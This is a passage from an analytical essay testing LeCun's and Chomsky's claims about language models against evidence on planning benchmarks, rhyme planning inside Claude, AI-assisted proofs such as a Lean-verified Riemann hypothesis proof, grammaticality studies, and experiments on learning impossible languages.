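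Results also varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, where the same few actions repeat, while the best planning program solved 38. In Blocksworld it often used a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom. Sokoban has no such method, and a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a player has to look ahead. Gemini solved 15 of the Sokoban problems, against 22 for Scorpion Maidu. It is therefore weaker where planning requires the most search, though still far above GPT-3.5's score of zero.

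The planning programs also need far fewer computing resources. They typically solved a problem within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. They also keep a clear lead when the task is to find the shortest plan rather than any valid one.

LeCun still says that language models cannot plan. In the 2026 interview with Gamble, he said that a system must predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that language models are "completely incapable of doing this". At Brown in April, the university reported, he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. For problems like those of Corrêa and colleagues, "completely incapable" is wrong. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem without feedback, and each step had to be possible in the situation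 that the earlier steps had produced. LeCun can reply that the prompt stated what each action does, whereas a robot or a household assistant has to know this already. That distinction is fair, but it leaves a claim about knowledge of the physical world rather than about planning as such.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

LeCun complained to Fridman that a language model does not decide what to say before it says it. That ability is more basic than solving puzzles, and testing for it means looking inside the network.

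Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that was not a reasoning model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognizable idea, such as a particular word. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model wrote.

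In one test, the researchers gave the model the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

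An active feature might have no effect on what follows, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although that did not rhyme. In both cases the earlier words of the line changed to suit the new ending, so the model was using the chosen word as a target.

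This refutes the claim that token-by-token generation rules out deciding in advance. The evidence is especially clear because Haiku wrote no intermediate steps and used no search program or tool. However, the plan covered only one short line, and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Holding two candidate rhymes ready also falls far short of what LeCun means by planning, which is comparing several courses of action by their results.

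### Mathematics

LeCun's claim about mathematics has held up worst. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved under 2%. The writer Benjamin Todd forecast that models would solve 32% by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September, he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

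Open problems are a better test than any benchmark, because training data cannot contain a solution nobody has found. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

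The run began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and several independent mathematicians verified the result (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program checks every step (Computational Complexity, 2026, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*).

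In August Anthropic published a result by Claude on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which Claude found after being asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to the company, Claude tried 650 ideas in a first session, and all of them failed. In a second session it directed about 60 copies of itself. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output in total. Claude then wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, and two of the company's mathematicians did so.

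Claude searched by generating tokens, trying options and dropping those that failed. A system that could never recover from a wrong turn could not have continued after its first failed idea. LeCun told Gamble that language models "don't have any ability to really search for an answer". That may be true of a single prediction step, but it is not true of a model that can write, test and discard attempts.

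Also in August, a team of Claude agents began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and finished after eleven days of largely unsupervised work. Anthropic says that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. Mathematicians already had a proof, so this tested long and accurate execution rather than discovery.

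### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple, well-understood set, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day and explains how volunteers checked it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming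 languages, then accepted the proof.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He gave the example of a technical construction that has to be repeated many times in a chain, where Claude proposed that the chain's length grow with the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that sells Claude, but the proof's validity does not depend on his account.

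Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, cited months of expert guidance, Lean, and the two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Mathlib. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which had few consequences elsewhere. He also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in it, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description. Mathematicians will be better able to judge once they have digested the argument, but its length makes that harder. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first estimated a written version at over 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and that it would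 be about 60,000.

Marcus is right about this proof, but other results needed much less help. According to Quanta Magazine, as summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI released hundreds of solutions in October, and most came from a single prompt. Torres gives the number as 377, while Williams gives it as 706.

Lean's role also bears on LeCun's argument about errors. A model that had to write 17 million lines without correcting any would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of success. Nobody has shown that Claude is that accurate, and it didn't have to be, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. The proof is therefore strong evidence about what an autoregressive model can do with a checker, but weak evidence about how often it errs without one.

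Others besides LeCun underestimated the models. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis. Williams reports that forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

### Tools

The entry on tools was doubtful from the start, because in February 2023 researchers at Meta, LeCun's employer, had already presented Toolformer, a language model that learned to call a calculator and a search engine. The entry is more defensible if it means that the models of early 2024 used tools unreliably. That has changed. While working on the zeta function in August 2026, Claude ran 2,400 commands on a computer, wrote hundreds of Python programs and downloaded 54 papers.

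Whether success with tools contradicts LeCun's slide depends on which models he meant. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon and colleagues, 2023), a survey he co-wrote, described models that call outside programs as departing from "the pure language modeling paradigm". If the slide covers only pure models, a model that uses a calculator well would not contradict it. But the slide would then be true by definition, since a pure model in this sense uses no tools.

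### Which systems the claims cover

People also disagree about whether reasoning models count as LLMs. In December 2024, o3, the successor to o1, did well on a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet had built to expose the limits of language models. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and treated it as a different kind of system. The researchers who tested o1 on PlanBench likewise called it a "large reasoning model" and kept the term "LLM" for its predecessors. Corrêa and colleagues use "LLM" for both reasoning models and their predecessors. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, argues that DeepSeek-R1 is "a vanilla LLM in its fundamental structure".

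LeCun's own remarks support both answers to whether reasoning models count. In March 2024 he told Fridman that an understanding of the physical world was out of reach for "the type of LLMs that we are working with today", which leaves room for other types (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). In LeCun and Manyika, he excluded systems in which a second network picks the best of many answers, because there is "no search in a pure LLM". But the plan for superintelligence that he dismissed in December 2025 included "new tweaks on RL", or reinforcement learning (Kim, 2025, *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI*). Reasoning models are the main product of such tweaks, so he evidently did not think that reinforcement learning exempts a model from his criticism.

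His claims have two main readings. On one, the defect lies in generating an answer token by token. On the other, it lies in learning from text alone. The results bear on them differently:

| System | Training beyond text prediction | Help while answering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Fine-tuning | None | Chose a rhyme before writing the line |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | None | Solved 157 of 360 planning problems |
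| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reinforcement learning, images | None | Solved 245 of 360 planning problems |
| Claude, with Alpöge | Reinforcement learning, images | A mathematician, Lean | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |

DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful case if the claims are read as being about token-by-token generation. OpenAI and Google do not fully disclose how their models produce answers, so a skeptic could suspect that GPT-5 or Gemini uses a hidden search program. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, and anyone can run the model and see that it writes one token after another, with no second network choosing among candidates. R1 meets LeCun's description of a pure model, yet it solved 157 problems on which GPT-3.5 scored zero. Reinforcement learning changed its probabilities, but LeCun's argument about errors had allowed for such training since 2023. On this reading, reasoning models count, and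 they have refuted the claims that token-by-token generation rules out planning and mathematics.

The claim holds up better if it is about training on text alone. In late November 2026, ten days after the Riemann proof, IT之家 reported that LeCun had again said such training will never produce human-level AI. The leading models also learn from images and from programs that check their answers, so their successes don't show what text alone can do. R1 is closer to a test of text alone, since it has no images and its rewards came from tasks in text. antirez adds that as few as 1,000 worked examples can be enough for a model to start solving hard mathematical problems by reasoning. So few examples could hardly teach the ability from scratch, which suggests that the model had already learned most of it by predicting text.

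But neither result reaches human-level AI, which is what LeCun's statement is about. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding, which would fit LeCun's view well. However, this reading no longer applies to the systems people argue about. If text alone is the problem, adding cameras to a token predictor might solve it, so LeCun needs a separate argument that this would fail.

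### When narrowing a claim is fair

Narrowing a claim is a legitimate clarification if the new boundary follows from the original reason for the claim and the narrower version still rules out something observers could check. It helps if the proponent drew the boundary before the results came in.

By this standard, LeCun can fairly exclude the Riemann proof from his argument about errors, because he assumed that nothing repairs mistakes, and Lean catches them. He had also distinguished pure models from models that use outside programs as early as 2023. His remaining claim, that a model working without a checker will fail at sufficiently long tasks, can still be tested.

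He has changed his position on mathematics, however. In 2026 he told Gamble that language models work well for mathematics and code because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" there. In October he said, according to IT之家, that both fields involve predictable sequences. But mathematics was just as symbolic in March 2024, when he listed it among the things the models were not good for. The reasons he gave then, growing errors and fixed computation per token, apply to a long proof more than to almost any other text. By removing mathematics from the list, he therefore concedes a failed prediction, even if his new view is correct.

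LeCun's new explanation is also imprecise. The notation of a proof may be predictable, but its content isn't always, or mathematicians would have proved the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Marcus instead argues that computers can check mathematics, so models can learn and work by trial and error. If LeCun is right, models should do well with any orderly system of symbols, including legal contracts, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. Marcus's explanation implies that they should do worse with contracts than in a simulated factory, where events are continuous but a program can measure success.

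According to the November report by IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that they need to run simulations of the physical world to gain intuition before they derive formulas or write code. If he is right, models without such simulations will not produce a deep new idea in mathematics. Alpöge's account of the chain construction is evidence against this, provided that other mathematicians agree the idea was new and that Claude supplied it.

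The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go furthest, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight, so they don't count 17 million lines of Lean as one. Mathematicians do want understanding as well as certainty, and the definition may describe what they value. But De Toffoli and Duede use it to settle what looked like a question of fact, as Chomsky did when he dismissed prediction without explanation as pseudoscience. They would be making a prediction only if they said that mathematicians will never extract an argument they can follow from the Lean code. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the code greatly, and soon.

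## Whether models can interpret and explain sentences and events

Much of the New York Times essay of March 2023 also depends on what counts as an explanation. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that language models cannot explain the rules of English syntax and may therefore misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". They also wrote that machine learning can predict that a dropped apple will fall but cannot explain why. Experimenters can test these claims if explaining means producing a correct explanation.

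### Who would talk to whom

The sentence about John makes a good test because removing one word reverses the roles:

| Sentence | Who would talk | Who would listen |
|---|---|---|
| John is too stubborn to talk. | John | Anyone |
| John is too stubborn to talk to Bill. | John | Bill |
| John is too stubborn to talk to. | Anyone | John |

In "John is too stubborn to talk to", the final "to" has no object. English speakers understand John to be the missing object, so someone else must be doing the talking. Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program might instead treat the sentence like "John ate", where the missing object is unspecified, and it would then wrongly take John to be the one talking.

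ChatGPT avoided the mistake at least once. On the day the essay appeared, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter asked it what the sentence means and posted the reply in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT correctly took John to be the listener, answering that he is unwilling to listen and that his stubbornness makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him.

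One correct reply is weak evidence. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus defended the essay but conceded that single examples prove little about a system as erratic as ChatGPT. Chomsky had also discussed the sentence in his 1986 book *Knowledge of Language*, so the correct reading had been in print for decades. The word "stubborn" also hints at the correct reading, because people often complain that stubborn people won't listen. "Ann is too shy to talk to" would be a better test, since shyness suggests that Ann won't talk, while the grammar makes her the listener. Invented words would remove such clues. Someone who reads that Ann is "too brellish to argue with" doesn't know what "brellish" means but still knows that other people would be doing the arguing.

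The closest published experiments appear to use related constructions. *The Curious Case of Control* (2022) tested language models on pairs like "Tom told Ann to leave", where Ann would leave, and "Tom promised Ann to leave", where Tom would. Because the "told" pattern is far more common in text, the researchers expected the models to get "promised" wrong, as children do. Instead, most of the models got "told" wrong, choosing Tom. A model that always chose the subject would also misread the sentence about John, so the concern raised in the essay was reasonable for the models of 2022.

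Children need years to learn a construction much like the one in the essay, though the essay describes them as acquiring grammar "automatically and speedily". According to *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021), the linguist Carol Chomsky reported in 1969 that children as old as 10 may take "Donald is hard to see" to mean that Donald is doing the seeing. If a 10-year-old can outgrow this mistake, the same mistake by a model would not show that the model's design rules out the correct reading.

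*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models with invented nouns, though on a different construction. The sentence "She drank the whole jug" leads readers to take "jug" to mean what is in it. The researchers presented an invented noun as a container and then used it where the construction calls for contents. People preferred the contents reading 94% of the time, GPT-5.4 75%, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, 85%. The models had never read about the invented objects, so both had learned something about the construction itself, but they applied it less consistently than people. The two models' scores are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5.4 chose between readings while the researchers scored Qwen by the probabilities it gave.

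### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

The same difference in method is behind a dispute over whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. The models were ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and each was asked about every sentence ten times. There were ten sentences for each of eight grammatical phenomena, and half of the 80 broke a rule. Some lacked a verb, as in "The cake that the guest who the host invited was delicious", which needs a verb such as "brought" after "invited".

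Overall, the models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their answers were heavily skewed toward "yes". Davinci3 answered "yes" 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time, so it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but also about 83% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also reversed their previous answer to the same sentence roughly one time in five. Eighty English speakers who judged the same sentences were more consistent and far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were not sensitive to the violations.

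Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalyzed the material without asking the models anything. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version. The models were perfect or nearly perfect on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was center embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, as in the sentence about the cake. People did badly there too, judging only 47% of those sentences correctly. The higher the probability a model assigned to a sentence relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with a correlation of about 0.7.

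Both results can be true of the same model. A model that gives a grammatical sentence a probability of one in a trillion and its ungrammatical partner one in 50 trillion easily passes the comparison. If asked separately whether each sentence is grammatically correct, the same model might answer "yes" with a probability of 90% for the grammatical sentence and 80% for the ungrammatical one, and so usually accept both. To answer well, a model must connect what it has learned about English with the phrase "grammatically correct" and set a sensible threshold. Hu and colleagues cite Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, as evidence that asking models for judgments systematically underestimates what they have learned.

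Comparing probabilities works only if the two sentences closely match. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair are correlated, since both depend heavily on what the sentence is about, and that the correlation weakens as their meanings diverge. Using a closely matched pair therefore cancels most of the effect of subject matter on probability, which Chomsky had pointed out with "New York" and "Dayton, Ohio".

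In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that Hu and colleagues had applied different standards to people and models. The objection is fair for the comparison of probabilities, since the people had to answer a question about one sentence at a time. It is weaker against another of Hu and colleagues' experiments. In the original study, people had pressed one of two keys, while the models could reply freely. Hu and colleagues gave the models the instructions that people had seen, including the two permitted answers, and the bias toward "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, even under the original team's scoring.

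Some of that marking is debatable. Dentella and colleagues marked "themselves" as wrong when it referred to one person, which many English speakers allow. They also counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their participants accepted such sentences. Such marking makes it easier for a model that follows textbook rules to outscore people.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that Hu and colleagues' results strongly qualify the negative findings. That seems right. Dentella and colleagues showed that early models judged grammar unreliably when asked, but these models nearly always preferred the grammatical version of a sentence. A model insensitive to the violations would do so only half the time. In 2025 a stronger model, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini-high, still had trouble with some phrase-structure rules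 and with comparisons that sound acceptable but make no sense, like "More people have been to Paris than I have".

### Explaining the rules

The essay claims that models may misread the sentence about John because they cannot explain the rules of syntax. But nearly every English speaker understands the sentence, and hardly any could state the rule behind it. Hu and colleagues also distinguish understanding a sentence from explaining its rules, citing Chomsky's 1986 book among others. Whether models can explain the rules therefore needs a separate test.

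In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) asked models to do the work of a linguist. The paper's 2025 version covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a preview of the reasoning model o1. The researchers wrote 120 new problems, 30 for each of four tasks, so that no model could have memorized the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics graded every answer, which counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

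One task used ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a medical cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. The models had to draw a tree diagram for each reading, showing which words form a unit. All four models usually recognized that a sentence was ambiguous, but only o1 drew correct trees for both readings of this one. GPT-3.5 treated "her cast" as a unit in both trees, although it is a unit only in the first reading.

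Another task tested recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same type. The models had to identify the recursion, draw the sentence's syntax tree, and add another layer. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", o1 inserted another clause in the middle so that the prose was by a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired. The new sentence is nearly unreadable but grammatical. Such sentences are so rare in ordinary text that o1 could hardly have produced one by copying a common pattern.

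The task on movement is closest to the essay's example. In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" comes first but refers to the time of arriving, and linguists mark its original position with a *t*. Some of the 30 sentences were like "Donald is hard to see", in which "Donald" is also the missing object of "see". Beguš and colleagues don't report a separate score for these sentences, but o1 got about 28 of all 30 right.

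For the last task, the researchers invented 30 small languages of 40 words each and asked the models for the rule that governed certain sounds. In one language, consonants like *f*, *s* and *z* doubled between vowels, as in "affo" and "amessi". The correct rule has to state which sounds change, what they become, and where this happens. O1 gave the full rule. Llama wrote that the consonants double before any vowel, but the *h* in "hao" stands before a vowel and stays single. GPT-4 added a condition about stress, although the word list did not mark stress.

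| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both structures of an ambiguous sentence | 33% or less | 63% |
| Draw the structure of a recursive sentence | about 36% | 87% |
| Mark where a moved word came from | 20% to 27% | 93% |
| State where a sound rule applies | under 14% | 63% |

Judging by these scores, the essay was right about the models of its time, since GPT-4 came out six days after it and failed most of the harder tasks. But Chomsky and colleagues had called the defects "ineradicable", and o1, released 18 months later, could explain many of the rules. Beguš and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from o1's chain of thought, because analyzing a sentence takes several steps that build on one another. Roni Katzir had found in 2023 that asking ChatGPT again did not improve its answers, and concluded that "further time and resources are of no use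 to ChatGPT". He may have been right about ChatGPT, but time to work through a problem apparently helped o1 a great deal.

The experiment has limits. O1 applied tree diagrams and the theory behind them, which descends from Chomsky's own work, to new material, but it had learned both from text, as a student would, rather than inventing them. The graders ignored mistakes irrelevant to the skill they were scoring, and the prompt for the invented languages named the sounds to look at. O1 also failed on more than a third of the ambiguous sentences and sound rules, and it said that three recursive sentences were not recursive, a question the weaker models always got right. Since o1 is two years old, its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026.

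Other work suggests that models can apply grammatical analysis beyond familiar examples. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) describes research on glossing, which means labeling the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. In languages with little written material, language models glossed text better than networks trained specifically for the task.

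A defender of the essay could answer that o1 is a different case because it was trained with reinforcement learning, and the essay says only that correct explanations "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". The low scores of the older models fit this narrower claim. But the claim covers only one method of training, and the essay applied its conclusion to machine learning in general.

### The apple

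For Chomsky and colleagues, explaining why an apple falls requires a cause (gravity) and a counterfactual (without gravity, it would not have fallen). Answering a counterfactual question requires changing one thing about the actual situation, keeping the rest fixed, and working out what would follow. Successful prediction does not guarantee that ability. Suppose two switches control a lamp and have always been on together or off together. Anyone who has watched them can predict the lamp perfectly, but can't tell from that whether it would have stayed on if only the left switch had been off. It would have if either switch alone can light the lamp, but not if the lamp needs both. The record of past events is the same in both cases, so answering the question requires knowing how the lamp is wired.

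This supports the essay's view that prediction and explanation differ. It does not show that a language model is confined to prediction in this sense, because the text it learns to predict includes many descriptions of causes, experiments and hypothetical cases. A model can learn to reproduce these descriptions, and perhaps to reason in the same way about new cases.

The arguments over the apple example in March 2023 settled little. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski attacked it on a mailing list for machine-learning researchers. Marcus agreed that it was anecdotal but thought that Sejnowski's own examples were no better. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, lists a broader study from that year in which both models generally outperformed the best existing causal algorithms at working out what causes what and at answering counterfactual questions. This result contradicts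 the claim that such models can only describe and predict, if that claim is about their answers. But when a question is about familiar causes, a model may simply remember the answer.

*Does ChatGPT have Theory of Mind?* (2023) calls this problem "parrotting" and gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, whose proof was probably in ChatGPT's training data. Models have since removed this doubt in mathematics by proving theorems that nobody had proved before.

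An equivalent test for causes would use a situation that no text describes. An experimenter could invent a machine with made-up parts, state how they interact, describe one run, and ask the model what would have happened if one part had been missing. Some versions should include a backup, like the second switch, so that the usual answer, "it would not have happened", is wrong. The experimenter could then change only the wiring and see whether the model's answer changes too.

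Two experiments partly match this design. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the problems with random names, which required working out the consequences of actions it had not taken. However, the tests supplied the rules, and none of the problems involved an alternative to something that had already happened.

In Beguš and colleagues' invented languages, o1 had to find the sound rule itself, and it found where the rule applied in 19 of the 30 languages. The essay says that intelligence requires stating "what could and could not be the case", which a sound rule does. If *f* always doubles between vowels, for example, "affo" is a possible word and "afo" is not. A sound rule isn't a physical cause like gravity, so this result doesn't show how well models explain unfamiliar events, but it does contradict the essay's statement that they are "incapable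 of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

### When a correct explanation is not enough

"Explain" in the essay could also mean that a system must understand what it is explaining. On this reading, a model could account correctly for every falling apple without explaining any of them. Chomsky and colleagues give no test for such understanding. Their wording mostly favors the other, more testable reading, since they describe the missing ability as one "to say" what is not the case and what could not be.

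Marcus gave the best defense of the stricter reading. He argued that a correct answer does not show how a system arrived at it, just as a stopped clock is right twice a day without keeping time. This is why, he said, psychologists study errors and generalization to new cases. He cited Minerva, a Google language model that could multiply two-digit numbers but failed completely with four-digit ones, which suggested that it was matching stored examples and had not learned how to multiply.

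The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton objected to drawing broad conclusions from errors. ChatGPT had said that the rear left side of a cat has four legs. Hinton reported that a young man with a learning disability, who managed well in daily life, gave the same answer, apparently because he counted the legs on both sides. Hinton argued that nobody would conclude from this mistake that the man understood nothing. Marcus replied that this argument did not address the stopped clock.

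Marcus reasonably treats failure on new cases as evidence that a model lacks the right internal representation, but by the same standard, success on new cases is evidence that it has one. O1 succeeded in this way when it worked out the sound rules of invented languages. This does not prove that o1 analyzes language as people do, and researchers would have to look inside a model to find out. Beguš and colleagues cite work that has begun to do so, which found that transformers represented sentences in structures resembling syntactic trees.

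The MetaFilter user who posted ChatGPT's reply also doubted that the model understood language as people do, and compared it to a Go champion who meets aliens. The aliens converse by placing tokens on a grid, and their grammar happens to match the rules of Go. They might think the champion was talking intelligently with them, although the champion was only playing a game. The champion is intelligent, but not about what the aliens are discussing. The analogy works because the champion knows nothing else about the aliens. It fits a model less well if the model can also answer new questions about what the tokens mean, act on the answers, and detect when they are wrong.

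Chomsky wrote in an email, which Marcus added to his post, that if the models' performance improves, "it only reveals more clearly their fundamental and irremediable flaws", because they would improve just as much on impossible languages. Researchers have tested that claim by training models on both possible and impossible languages.

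## Whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

Chomsky's email repeats a claim he and his colleagues made in the New York Times essay, that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". This is the most testable claim in the essay, because it compares two learning tasks and doesn't depend on what anyone means by understanding. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) explain that testing it means checking whether models also struggle where people supposedly fail, whereas normal benchmarks check whether models succeed where people succeed.

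### Comparing learning curves

To run the test, researchers take a large body of real text and rewrite every sentence by a rule that no human language uses. They train identical networks on the two versions, starting from random parameters, and measure each network's perplexity at intervals on new sentences in the language it was trained on. If the essay is right, perplexity should fall equally fast on both versions and reach the same level.

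The comparison is fair as long as the rewriting rule is reversible. The chain rule of probability works for tokens in any order, so a perfect predictor would give a reversed sentence the same total probability as the original. If a network does worse on reversed English, the cause is how the network learns, because reversed text is just as predictable in principle.

In 2020 Mitchell and Bowers ran the only experiment behind the essay's claim. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on unnatural material such as partly reversed sentences. The networks still learned number agreement, such as using "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". This showed that one kind of network could learn some impossible patterns, but the essay's claim covered transformers too. Quanta Magazine reported that in August 2023 Julie Kallini, who had just started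 graduate school at Stanford, looked for later experiments and found none.

### One sentence in eight kinds of altered English

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison with the smallest version of GPT-2. They used BabyLM, about 100 million words of text meant to approximate how much English a child encounters. For each altered version of the text, they trained five networks from different random starting points, each for 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the data.

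GPT-2 splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, because it breaks "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". The rules work on tokens, so most of them scatter the pieces of that word:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order, different for each sentence | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
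| One fixed order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversed after a marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Reversed completely | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb ending, S, placed four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
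| Verb ending, S, placed four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

Kallini and colleagues compared the shuffled versions with ordinary English. They compared the reversed versions with English that had the marker R inserted at the same random places, because an unpredictable marker raises perplexity by itself. For the last two rules, the control put the verb ending directly after the verb, using S for a singular subject, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", and P for a plural one.

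### What the small networks found hard

After about 500 training steps, the networks' perplexities clearly differed. In each family, the control had the lowest perplexity. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed orders for each sentence length. Shuffling within small groups raised perplexity less than shuffling within large ones. The reversed versions came much closer to their control, and the differences among the versions with moved verb endings were very small.

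Kallini and colleagues published these results as graphs, but *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for most of the same alterations, using about a tenth as much text. Its GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.2 on ordinary English, 30.3 when every other token was moved to the front, 36.8 when all sentences of the same length were shuffled the same way, and 42.7 when the order was random. Complete reversal raised perplexity only from 21.0 to 21.2, while placing the verb ending four words after the verb raised it from 24.3 to 32.1.

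Perplexity averages over whole sentences, so it can hide a weakness that affects a single token. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured how well the networks predicted the verb ending. The control network predicted it best and responded most strongly when it was missing. The other networks also learned where the ending belonged, but less well, and they were better at counting tokens than words.

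A third experiment traced where the networks stored information about whether a subject was singular or plural. The researchers ran a network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced its internal activity at one layer and position with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the network now gave the plural ending a higher probability than the singular one. They repeated this at each layer and position. In the control network and both counting networks, the information stayed at the subject through the early layers, then moved to the last token before the ending. The control network reached nearly perfect results on this test after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than the other two.

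These results contradict the "equal facility" claim for GPT-2 and English. However, the largest differences came from shuffled text, which is unlike any borderline case linguists have proposed. The differences in overall perplexity were small for rules that count words, the standard example of an impossible rule in linguistics.

### Objections to the comparison

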